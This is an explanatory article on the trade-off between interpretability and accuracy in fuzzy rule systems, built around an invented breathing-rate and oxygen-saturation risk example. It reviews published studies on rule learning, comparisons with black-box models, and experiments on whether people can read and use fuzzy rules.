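The remaining remedy is to state which calculation method was chosen and what side effects it has. In the table, "points" are the values 0, 5 and 10, and the last two columns give the scores as the breathing rate rises.

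| "And" | Method | Possible range | Saturation 93, rate 20 to 22 | Saturation 91, rate 20 to 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Centroid | 1.67 to 8.33 | 5.38 to 5.38 | 6.73 to 6.30 |
| Minimum | Mean of the maxima | 0 to 10 | 5.00 to 5.00 | 9.50 to 8.75 |
| Minimum | Points, like conclusions merged | 0 to 10 | 7.00 to 7.00 | 9.00 to 8.57 |
| Minimum | Points, every rule counts | 0 to 10 | 7.00 to 8.33 | 9.00 to 9.29 |
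| Product | Centroid | 1.67 to 8.33 | 5.51 to 5.51 | 7.26 to 7.26 |
| Product | Points, every rule counts | 0 to 10 | 7.00 to 8.20 | 9.00 to 9.50 |

The last row behaves most as a reader of the rules would expect, and its output can never fall as the rate rises. When the product is used to compute rule strengths, the strengths of all the rules that fire add up to 1. Raising the rate shifts strength from rule 2 to rule 3 and from rule 5 to rule 6, and in a monotone rule base the rule that gains strength never has a lower conclusion than the rule that loses it. This argument holds for any number of inputs and does not require a smooth rule base.

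The drawback is that "Medium" in a conclusion now stands for the number 5, and somebody has to justify that number. Strictly speaking, the system is now a simple Takagi–Sugeno system with words as labels. Pham and Castellani note the same equivalence for the height method when the concluding curves are symmetrical. They also warn against defuzzification methods with adjustable parameters that a program learns from data, because the effect of some of those parameters is hard to see. A designer who wants a different output can instead change a rule or a curve, where a reviewer will find the change.

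## What transparency costs in predictive accuracy

A Mamdani system can pass every check described so far and still predict worse than an unreadable model. To keep it transparent, the designer uses few rules, familiar words and curves that match what people mean by those words. Each choice limits how closely the output can follow the data.

### Where a cost could come from

The rules' conclusions are coarse. In the invented system, patients who perfectly fit either rule 2 or rule 4 score 5, because both rules conclude that risk is Medium. Suppose the true risk, based on hospital records, is 5.8 for the first group and 4.3 for the second. Moving the Medium curve cannot correct both scores. The best compromise, 5.05, is off by 0.75 for each group. The designer could add another word for risk, but after a few such additions the words would be hard to tell apart.

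A short rule base also gives the same output for cases that differ only in variables it omits. If low saturation were more dangerous in older patients, the six rules could not account for it, because none of them uses age. Adding age as an input with three terms would triple the grid to 18 rules.

Partitions may also fit the data poorly. Suppose risk jumps at 17 breaths a minute. The curve for Raised climbs steadily from 15 to 20, so the score can only rise gradually. A program could make the curve much steeper around 17, but "raised" would no longer match the clinicians' definition.

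Casillas and colleagues call interpretability and accuracy contradictory aims, one of which prevails in practice, and they cite Zadeh's principle of incompatibility. But that principle does not quantify the loss of accuracy in a particular case.

### What the approximation theorem promises

In the early 1990s, several researchers proved that fuzzy systems can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. For a continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance ε above 0, there is a fuzzy system F such that

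|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x.

This seems to rule out any loss of accuracy, but the proof works by adding rules. The argument is simplest for a system whose conclusions are single points, whose terms sum to one and whose "and" is the product:

1. Place the peaks of the terms on an evenly spaced grid, with a distance h between neighbours.
2. Write one rule for each grid point, and use the value of f at that point as its conclusion.
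3. For any input x, only the rules at the corners of the surrounding grid cell fire, so the output is a weighted average of f at those corners.
4. If f changes by at most L per unit of each input, and there are m inputs, no corner value differs from f(x) by more than mLh. The average cannot differ by more than that either.
5. Choose h = ε/(mL).

With inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes mL/ε + 1 terms per input. For two inputs and L = 1, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 41 terms per input and 1,681 rules, while a tolerance of 0.005 requires 401 terms per input and 160,801 rules. Smooth functions need far fewer rules than the proof uses, but the number still grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. The rules may also need hundreds of different conclusions, far more than there are words for levels of risk.

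The theorem also assumes that the designer knows f, but designers usually have only a limited number of noisy records. In the system with 160,801 rules, at most four rules fire for each patient, so 10,000 patients would leave at least three-quarters of the rules without any data.

### Searching for the best compromises

If accuracy and transparency conflict, a designer can use a program to generate a range of compromises, then choose among them. Multi-objective evolutionary design generates these compromises by imitating natural selection.

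1. **Encode the candidates.** Each candidate is a complete fuzzy system written as a list of numbers. Rule 6 of the invented system might be (3, 1, 3), for the third term of breathing rate, the first of saturation and the third of risk. A 0 would mean that the rule ignores that input. Further numbers give the positions of the curves.
2. **Score each candidate on every objective.** Typical objectives are the error on the training data, the total rule length (the number of conditions in all the rules together) and a measure of meaning such as GM3M, which is 1 if the curves have not moved from their agreed positions.
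3. **Compare the candidates.** One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.
4. **Breed new candidates.** The program favours unbeaten candidates as parents, mixes their rules and makes small random changes, such as deleting a condition or shifting a curve.
5. **Repeat.** After many rounds, the program returns the candidates that no other candidate beats, known as the Pareto front.
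6. **Choose.** A person picks one system from the front, preferably after measuring the errors again on new data.

The following candidates are invented. Lower is better for error and length, and higher is better for GM3M.

| Candidate | Error | Total rule length | GM3M | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 6 | 1.00 | None |
| B | 0.90 | 12 | 0.95 | None |
| C | 0.85 | 14 | 0.60 | None |
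| D | 0.95 | 16 | 0.90 | B |
| E | 0.70 | 30 | 0.90 | None |
| F | 0.66 | 80 | 0.40 | None |

The front consists of A, B, C, E and F. Moving from A to B removes a quarter of the error for six more conditions, which most designers would accept. Moving from E to F adds 50 conditions and badly distorts the curves, but reduces the error by only 0.04. C's curves have moved so far that the words in its rules may mislead, though someone who looked only at error and length would consider it a sensible step up from B.

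A simpler approach minimises a weighted sum of the objectives. It can miss good compromises, as Khaled, Kaymak and Genga explain in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026). Suppose three systems have (error, length) scores of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0), with both measures scaled from 0 to 1. No system beats another on both measures. With weight w on error and 1 − w on length, their totals are 1 − w, 0.6 and w. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so the middle system never has the lowest total, even though many people would prefer it. Evolutionary search can find it, but takes much more computing.

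A front describes only one family of models on one dataset, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether a different kind of model would do better than all of them.

### Hand-set rules against fitted formulas

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) directly compared Mamdani and Takagi–Sugeno systems in *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry*. Both systems predicted how far a drone should turn to face a ground vehicle. A neural network drew a box around the vehicle in each camera image, and the fuzzy systems used the box's horizontal position, area and height-to-width ratio as inputs. Motion-capture cameras supplied the true angle for 6,169 images.

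Both fuzzy systems used the same 27 combinations of terms as conditions, such as "If the target is Left, Near and Tall". In the Mamdani system, each rule concluded with one of five terms, from "sharp left" to "sharp right". The researchers assigned these so that the target's position sets the direction and a near or tall target makes the turn sharper. In the Takagi–Sugeno system, each rule had a linear formula with four coefficients, and a program fitted all 108 to the training data. The results are averages over five random splits, each with 70% of the images for training.

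| Model | Mean error | Largest error | Within 1° | Turns towards the target's side of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamdani | 4.04° | 9.33° | 17.3% | 91.2% |
| Takagi–Sugeno | 0.14° | 1.25° | 99.7% | 90.3% |
| Random forest | 0.12° | 1.40° | 99.6% | 90.2% |
| Linear regression | 0.67° | 5.44° | 78.3% | 90.1% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it counts as a black-box model here. Linear regression fits a single formula to all the data.

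The Mamdani system's error is 29 times that of the Takagi–Sugeno system. Ahmari and colleagues attribute the gap to the form of inference and conclusions, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of form from that of fitting, because they set the Mamdani system's conclusions by hand and fitted the Takagi–Sugeno system's. The systems also differed in their operator for "and" and in the placement of their curves. One of the Mamdani system's faults may be easy to correct. Its term "zero" peaks at the middle of the range of training angles, which is 0° only if that range is symmetrical about 0°. A fairer test would have kept the 27 rules and five words but let a program choose the word for each rule and adjust the output curves.

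The most telling comparison is with linear regression, whose error was a sixth of the Mamdani system's. Its four coefficients are also quicker to read than the 27 hand-set rules, so the Mamdani system was less accurate without being simpler.

The Mamdani system's slightly higher direction score does not show that it steered correctly more often. The measure compares the predicted turn with the target's side of the image, and counts any turn of 3° or less as straight ahead. The Takagi–Sugeno system and the random forest predicted the true angle almost perfectly and scored about 90%, so the true angles themselves must score about 90%.

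The very low errors may not hold outside the laboratory. The drone stood still while a single vehicle moved around one arena, and the researchers split the images at random into training and test sets. A test image could then be nearly identical to a training image taken a moment earlier. Such overlap helps fitted models more than hand-written rules.

### Is a formula for each rule still readable?

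Ahmari and colleagues argue that the Takagi–Sugeno system stays interpretable because its conditions still use words. A reader can see when a rule applies but will find it harder to follow what the rule does.

If rule 2 of the invented system ended in "risk = 0.3 × rate − 1.6" and rule 3 in "risk = 0.1 × rate + 6", a nurse might conclude that each extra breath adds between 0.1 and 0.3 to the risk. But with normal saturation, the score would rise from 4.4 at a rate of 20 to 8.5 at a rate of 25, an average of 0.82 per breath. Most of the rise would come from the shift of weight from one formula to the other, which neither formula shows. In the drone system, up to eight rules fire at once, so a single prediction can mix eight formulas with 32 coefficients in total.

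Casillas and colleagues say that such conclusions obscure what each rule recommends but greatly improve the approximation. They also describe a compromise in which each rule concludes with a single number. "If rate is Raised and saturation is Normal, then risk is 5.8" is easy to read, and this format would solve the earlier problem of rules 2 and 4, since each could have its own number. But the conclusions no longer share a vocabulary, so a reader who sees 5.8, 6.1 and 6.3 in three rules cannot tell whether the differences matter.

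### Short rule lists and larger trees

Learning the rules from data removes the disadvantage of the drone experiment. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) built fuzzy rules the way programs build decision trees. At each step, their program adds the condition that best separates the classes, choosing only from the terms Low, Medium and High. The terms are the same in every rule, and their positions depend on how the training data are spread. The rules conclude with a class instead of a fuzzy term, so there is nothing to defuzzify.

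The researchers compared the learner with other methods on ten standard datasets, five of them medical. CART and C4.5 are long-established methods for learning ordinary decision trees, and RIPPER learns ordinary rules.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | 76.9% | 10.4 | 23.7 |
| Genetic fuzzy classifier | 76.9% | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| RIPPER | 76.9% | 16.0 | 31.4 |
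| Fuzzy Rule Reasoner | 81.1% | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| CART | 81.8% | 39.8 | 228.6 |
| C4.5 | 83.6% | 131.9 | 1,068.6 |

The fuzzy tree was 4.9 points less accurate than CART on average. Three datasets account for the whole gap. The fuzzy tree trailed by 28 points on Ring, an artificial dataset, and by 18 points each on Dermatology and Zoo. On the other seven datasets, it was 2.3 points more accurate on average.

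Badly placed partitions can greatly lower accuracy, as they did on the Ring dataset. When Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues let a program move the curves to separate the classes better, accuracy on Ring rose from 59.9% to 83.7%. Mean accuracy over all ten datasets rose to 79.7%, but almost all of that improvement came from Ring, and the other nine gained only 0.4 points on average.

Better curves did not help with Dermatology or Zoo, which have six and seven classes. With about ten rules, there were fewer than two per class on average, so the rule base may have been too short. However, in a separate test across all the datasets, accuracy improved up to 15 rules but was slightly lower at 30.

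The Fuzzy Rule Reasoner, a Mamdani learner that the same researchers developed earlier, came within a percentage point of CART's accuracy with about an eighth of the conditions. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy with short fuzzy rule lists therefore comes from how a program searches for them. Several of the datasets are very small, though. Appendicitis has 106 patients, so classifying one more patient correctly raises accuracy by almost a percentage point.

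### Keeping the curves apart during learning

Khaled and colleagues, who also ran the desalination comparison, tried to keep curves distinct while a program learned from data. Their method alternates between accuracy and distinguishability instead of adding them together. Each round of training has three steps:

1. With the curves fixed, calculate the conclusions that fit the data best.
2. Move and reshape the curves to reduce the prediction error.
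3. Move only the centres of the curves, so that neighbours are a chosen distance apart.

They tested it on nine datasets of 308 to 35,040 records and allowed five rules in each model. Each rule's output was a number, so these were Takagi–Sugeno systems. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains.

| Dataset | Accuracy only | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|
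| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Bike hire by day | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Bike hire by hour | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Power plant output | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Steel industry energy use | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The median loss in predictive accuracy was 0.01, and the loss was large only for airfoil noise. The distinguishability score rose to 0.50 from between 0.08 and 0.16.

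That score is a poor guide to whether people could tell the terms apart. For two neighbouring curves with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths s₁ and s₂, Khaled and colleagues define it as

D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²).

The five rules give each input five curves. If their centres stay on the scale from 0 to 1, as the researchers intended, the gaps between neighbours average at most 0.25. To score 0.5 at that spacing, neighbouring curves must also differ in width by 0.43, so a broad curve must sit beside a narrow one. Curves of the shape used here would then cross at a membership of 0.75 or higher, well above the usual 0.5. The experiment shows that a system can score high on this measure with little loss of accuracy, but not that it can keep its words distinct with little loss.

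Khaled and colleagues also tried the weighted total with 500 different weights per dataset. It did far worse. On concrete strength, for example, its R² was at most 0.38. Some weights put almost no emphasis on distinguishability, so poor training is a more likely explanation than a real conflict between the aims.

### Other readable models and the black boxes

A fuzzy system also has to compete with other models that people can read. An ordinary decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. A scoring system adds up points for a few facts, as doctors do with the Matutes score for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

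f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Anyone can plot f₁ to see how breathing rate affects the prediction. Some versions add a few terms that each depend on two inputs.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees, performed best on the 137 regression datasets. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and plain linear models were among the weakest. On the 79 classification datasets, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, and most of the other methods performed similarly. The comparison includes no fuzzy systems, so it doesn't show where a Mamdani system would rank.

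Additive models have interpretive problems too. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that several of them can predict about equally well while their curves look quite different. Partly for this reason, John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urges restraint in calling them interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

How far readable models fall behind black boxes depends heavily on the dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally. On five of them, the better of logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, which combines many trees. On the other two, it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19.

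The strongest black boxes for tables of data are now pretrained models, which are trained on many other tables before they are applied to the user's. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 41 methods on a benchmark called Beyond Arena, using Elo ratings, as in chess. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues explain in *TabArena* (2025) that a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons. For each method, the table also gives the percentage by which the best method on each dataset had a lower error, averaged over datasets.

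| Method | Elo, 44 regression datasets | Best method's advantage | Elo, 98 classification datasets | Best method's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,498 | 3.5% | 1,405 | 9.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,182 | 9.1% | 1,169 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 924 | 14.4% | 962 | 27.6% |
| Linear | 793 | 24.5% | 949 | 31.0% |

The last three rows show tuned versions that combine several models of the same kind. In classification, linear models and random forests perform almost equally well, but both do much worse than the pretrained models. The percentages are relative, so a 31% advantage could mean 6.9 errors instead of 10, or 0.69 instead of 1.

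Researchers have also tried to make the pretrained models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one whose predictions are weighted averages of known cases. On 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.2% of the original model's. A doctor could see which past patients influenced a prediction, but could not read a rule explaining why the model treated them as similar.

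### A readable system for diagnosing lymphoma

Readable rules can suit medical data that is much richer than a short table. In *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma*, Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used 19,493 blood samples. For each sample, an instrument had measured proteins, called markers, on tens of thousands of cells in each of three tubes.

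The FlowXAI system learns rules that pick out groups of cells by thresholds on the markers. Separate sets of rules handle each tube and each stage of the diagnosis, and a decision tree combines their results. The system labels each diagnosis "confident", "probable" or "challenging", depending on how much the sets of rules agree. The published rules use exact thresholds, so the result does not depend on fuzzy sets.

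Thrun and colleagues compared FlowXAI with a neural network from an earlier study, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100% for perfect classification and around 0 for guessing. On the hardest task, telling the types of lymphoma apart, FlowXAI scored 81.8% on all test cases and the network 83%. FlowXAI's score rose to 85.1% when the researchers left out the challenging cases, about 11% of the total, but this makes the comparison unequal in FlowXAI's favour because the network's score includes its difficult cases. The network's score also comes from a single split of the data, whereas FlowXAI's is an average over 100 splits. Overall, the two performed about equally well.

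FlowXAI could also learn from much less data than the network. Trained on 512 samples instead of 18,274, it scored 87% on the diagnoses it labelled confident. But these were only 49% of the test samples, and it scored 62% on the probable cases and 23% on the challenging ones.

The system did well on hairy cell leukaemia and poorly on some other types, even when each type had the same number of training samples. Thrun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the markers, which do not separate those types clearly. A black-box model given only the same markers would face the same limit.

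### Rudin's denial of a general trade-off

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that accuracy and interpretability do not generally conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or blood pressure. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once the inputs are properly prepared. She also argues that if many different models fit the data well, a readable one is probably among them, and that because people can see what is wrong with a readable model, they can correct the data and try again.

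Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose guessing gives 40 errors in 100 cases and a complex model gives 10. A simple model with 90% of that improvement would give 13, and whether the three extra errors matter depends on the decision.

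Rudin's argument is well supported for small tables that have a few meaningful inputs, each with a largely separate effect. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* adds that when one input is closely related to the quantity of interest, all the readable methods tend to perform similarly. In such cases, a complex model has little room to improve accuracy.

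Transparency reduces accuracy when the effect of one input depends on several others. Additive models lose accuracy on such data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*. A grid of rules would need a rule for each combination that matters. Transparency also reduces accuracy on tasks that need precise numbers, if the rules' conclusions must be chosen from a handful of words. The case for a trade-off has grown stronger as black-box models have improved. When Rudin wrote in 2018, the usual black-box competitors on tabular data were random forests and boosted trees, and the pretrained models now beat both.

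No short rule about individual pixels could recognise a vehicle in a raw image. The drone system used a neural network to find the vehicle, so its rules explain only what happens after the network draws a box around it. The rules in the lymphoma study, by contrast, used markers that already had a biological meaning.

A designer can rarely tell in advance which situation applies. For classification, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that measurable features of a dataset did not reliably predict which readable method would do best. A practical test is to fit an additive model and a strong black-box model to the same records as the Mamdani system and compare all three on new cases. If both models beat the Mamdani system, the designer can improve the rules or switch to the additive model without giving up readability. If only the black-box model does better, the data probably contain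 combinations of inputs that the rules miss, and the designer can look for them in the cases where its predictions differ most from the Mamdani system's.

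## Whether people understand fuzzy rules better

Accepting a less accurate model for the sake of readable rules makes sense only if people gain something by reading them. To test this, researchers can ask people whether a model is clear, ask them to predict its output without seeing it, or give them a task, such as choosing which patients a doctor should see first, and measure whether their choices improve.

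A good result on one measure does not guarantee good results on the others. A nurse might find the six rules of the invented system clear and still mispredict a score, because the centroid can differ from the score a reader would expect from the rules. Even a nurse who could predict every score might act on one based on a false reading from a loose oxygen sensor.

When studies of fuzzy rules have involved readers at all, they have mostly asked for opinions. The survey *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes fuzzy research that treated interpretability as a natural result of well-formed partitions and did not measure it. It also mentions that nobody had checked with users whether one graphical display for fuzzy rules was useful.

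### Opinions about whole rule bases

Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, surveyed 25 specialists at a 2017 fuzzy systems conference in Naples. The specialists ranked three systems that identify an iris's species from four measurements of the flower. A card showed each system's layout, membership functions and rules. One system was flat, with a full grid of rules, and the other two were hierarchies. The specialists ranked one set of systems with two terms per measurement and a larger set with three. The average ranks below, where 1 is best, are calculated from the published counts.

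| Set | System | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least interpretable | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Flat | 16 | 20% | 48% | 2.28 |
| Smaller | Parallel hierarchy | 12 | 76% | 8% | 1.32 |
| Smaller | Serial hierarchy | 12 | 8% | 56% | 2.48 |
| Larger | Flat | 81 | 20% | 60% | 2.40 |
| Larger | Parallel hierarchy | 27 | 72% | 12% | 1.40 |
| Larger | Serial hierarchy | 27 | 16% | 40% | 2.24 |

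Some people gave tied ranks, so the percentages for a set add up to more than 100.

Readability depended on more than the number of rules. The parallel hierarchy was clearly the most readable, although the serial hierarchy had just as many rules. In the smaller set, the serial hierarchy did slightly worse than a flat system with four more rules. It did better than the flat system only when the flat system had three times as many rules, and even then only slightly.

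The layout probably accounts for the difference. In a parallel hierarchy, two subsystems each combine two measurements, and a third combines their results. In a serial hierarchy, the first subsystem combines two measurements, the second combines that result with the third measurement, and the third combines the new result with the fourth measurement. A reader of the serial hierarchy has to follow intermediate results through a longer chain. The survey did not isolate this effect, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

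A sample of specialists is enough to refute the claim that fewer rules always look more readable, since specialists were the people most likely to believe it. It can't show what a nurse would prefer, because the participants already knew how to read a membership function. They also never had to classify a flower, so some who preferred the parallel hierarchy may have misread it. They disagreed about how hard the systems would be to design, with twelve ranking the 16-rule flat system as the least complex to design and twelve ranking it as the most complex.

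Razak and colleagues asked for ranks because an earlier web poll had found people more confident when ranking systems than when scoring them. Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) ran that poll to evaluate the most widely used interpretability indices, and reported it in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*. The answers looked completely different at first, but a closer comparison revealed some distinct user profiles. The researchers concluded that no single numerical index would be widely accepted, and that an index should adapt to the problem and to what its users value.

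More recent work supports their caution. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built FuzzIC, a tool that computes interpretability criteria from the literature, and tested the criteria in a user study. Some captured features that made rule bases significantly easier to interpret, but others mattered less than the researchers had expected. A designer who tries to meet every published criterion may therefore spend effort on properties that readers hardly notice.

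People can also value fuzzy statements without finding them clear. *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on monitoring bipolar disorder and depression. The system used fuzzy terms to describe acoustic features of patients' speech and how these related to mental state. Of the respondents, 75% agreed that the descriptions addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7% agreed that more such descriptions would help psychiatrists in daily care. They were more critical of the descriptions' clarity and the evidence behind them. These percentages could come from as few as 12 people, with nine and eleven agreeing.

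### Explanations in words and in numbers

Advocates of fuzzy systems often assume that people prefer words to numbers. *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* (Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in explanations from a fuzzy classifier, which assigned beers to one of eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength, using terms supplied by expert brewers. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a beer to count as another style.

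The researchers generated these explanations in three ways. Two methods found the other style's closest rule to the beer and stated it in words. The simpler one rounded every degree of membership to 0 or 1 before comparing, while the other used the unrounded degrees and so lost less information. The third method searched for the smallest numerical changes that would make the classifier choose the other style.

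For example, the classifier labelled one beer a Belgian Strong Ale, and the explanations described what would change the label to Stout. The simpler wording specified only a black colour. The fuller wording listed acceptable terms for all three features, including low or low-medium bitterness, although this beer's bitterness was medium-high. The numerical version specified a darker colour (30.501) and a lower strength (0.078).

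In the first survey, 18 people rated all three kinds of explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, 60 people each rated one kind on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Survey | Quality | Simpler wording | Fuller wording | With numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Informative | 4.64 | 5.09 | 4.94 |
| First | Trustworthy | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| First | Accurate | 4.56 | 4.51 | 5.02 |
| First | Relevant | 4.76 | 4.21 | 5.10 |
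| First | Readable | 5.70 | 4.21 | 5.67 |
| Second | Trustworthy | 3.38 | 3.12 | 3.35 |
| Second | Satisfying | 3.10 | 2.86 | 3.22 |

Words had no general advantage over numbers. The simpler wording and the numbers were almost equally readable, and the numbers scored higher on relevance and accuracy. The fuller wording, which followed the fuzzy sets most faithfully, scored lowest on everything except informativeness. However, most of the differences were small, and individual ratings varied by more than a point.

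Length seems to have mattered more than the choice between words and numbers. Stepin and colleagues scored the complexity of each explanation by averaging two quantities: its length as a fraction of 150 characters, and the share of the available terms that it used. For an explanation of L characters, this gives

complexity = ½ · min(L, 150)/150 + ½ · (1/3) · Σ (terms used / terms available),

where the sum runs over the features mentioned and the 3 is the number of features in the data. The simpler wording for the Stout has 46 characters and uses one of five colour terms, so it scores 0.19. The fuller wording scores 0.68. Across the 15 explanations in the first survey, more complex ones seemed much less readable (a correlation of −0.87) but somewhat more informative (0.55). Complexity had no clear relation to trust in either survey.

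These are still opinions, mostly from researchers. Half of the people in the first survey had expertise in fuzzy logic, and more than half in each survey held a doctorate. They rated accuracy without being able to run the classifier on a changed beer. For the Stout, they rated the numerical version most accurate, at 5.83 against 4.78 and 3.89, but precise figures can look accurate even when they are not. Stepin and colleagues also left out every beer the system misclassified, so the surveys could not show whether an explanation helps people notice a mistake.

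Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, tries to estimate reading effort without testing readers. The condition "petal length ≤ 2.9" scores 2, one point for the variable and one for the number. "Petal length is low" scores 4 if the variable has three terms, because a fuzzy term adds as many points as the variable has terms. For a reader with no special preferences, the effort for an unordered set of simple rules is the sum of these scores, plus one for each "not".

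By this count, a fuzzy rule set for the iris data takes twice as much effort as a crisp set (one with exact thresholds) that draws the same boundaries between species, 36 points against 18. The fuzzy set was also the most demanding of six rule sets for four of Sabbatini's five invented types of reader. But this result depends on how many points the model assigns to a fuzzy term. If a familiar word counted as one point, like a number, the fuzzy total would also be 18. The model assumes that "low" is harder to take in than "≤ 2.9", which an experiment would need to test.

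### Predicting what a model will do

Experiments on prediction have used crisp rules and formulas, so they provide only indirect evidence about fuzzy rules. They do show that people can have difficulty understanding even simple rules. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive display of 20 rules, each with up to three conditions, to answer questions about a neural network that predicted diabetes. They took just under 15 minutes on average to complete 12 tasks. One participant struggled to understand that the conditions in a rule were joined only by "and".

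Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested the two main formats for explaining a model on 340 people. Some saw a decision tree, some a list of weights for adding up the attributes, and some both. The participants had to predict a neural network's output for wines or mushrooms, and to find a change in one attribute that would reverse that output.

The better format depended on the data. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes did not. Earlier comparisons had also produced conflicting results, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that neither format is best in every case. People found it harder to reverse an output than to predict one.

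A particular weakness of rules was that people made significantly less accurate predictions from memory than when they could read the rules. This is a reason to keep a Mamdani system's rules on the screen, even if there are only six. The trees in this experiment used numerical thresholds. Rules in words, such as "if rate is High, then risk is High", may be easier to remember, but the experiment did not test them.

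A preliminary study recorded how 24 students reasoned. With a decision tree, they compared one attribute with its threshold, then moved to the next attribute along a single path. With weights, they either estimated the sum or looked for the attributes that mattered most. A Mamdani system requires both kinds of reasoning, because the reader has to match the patient to several rules and then weigh their conclusions.

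People can describe a rule correctly and still predict poorly with it. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI system's decisions, then predicted further decisions and described the rule behind them. With fully correct explanations, 14 people described the rule correctly, and 12 of those predicted at least 80% of the decisions. When the explanations were only 85% correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of them predicted that well. A hospital that tested nurses by asking them to recite the rules could therefore overestimate how well they understood the scores.

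### Deciding with a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a clear model leads to better decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and, for those used in the main comparisons, the same predictions. Only the presentation differed. Some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw a black box. The model used either these two features or eight.

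People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but this did not improve their own price estimates. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this had no visible effect on the prices they gave.

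The researchers also tested whether people would notice a serious error by including a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced this apartment because it did not account for the odd combination. Anyone who looked at the formula could have seen that extra bathrooms would inflate the price.

| Experiment | People | Procedure | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
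| 1 | 1,250 | People guessed the model's output, saw it, then gave their own price | They corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | They corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before they saw any model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | People did not guess the output, and half saw a warning about unusual apartments | They corrected the error less, but only without the warning |

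Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who understood the formula could work out the model's inflated price in advance, and they may have stayed close to it after writing it down. The fourth experiment removed that step, but the difference remained, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Alternatively, the formula may have taken up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. The effect of the warning fits this second explanation, because once people knew that the apartment was unusual, those who saw the formula corrected the error about as well as the rest.

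A rule trace could distract a nurse in the same way. Someone checking four rules and their firing strengths may not ask whether the saturation reading is believable. The experiments suggest two precautions. The program can flag unusual readings separately from the trace, and the nurse can record a judgement before seeing the score. But a short rule in words may demand less attention than a formula with dollar amounts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that results might differ with rule lists, medical tasks or expert users.

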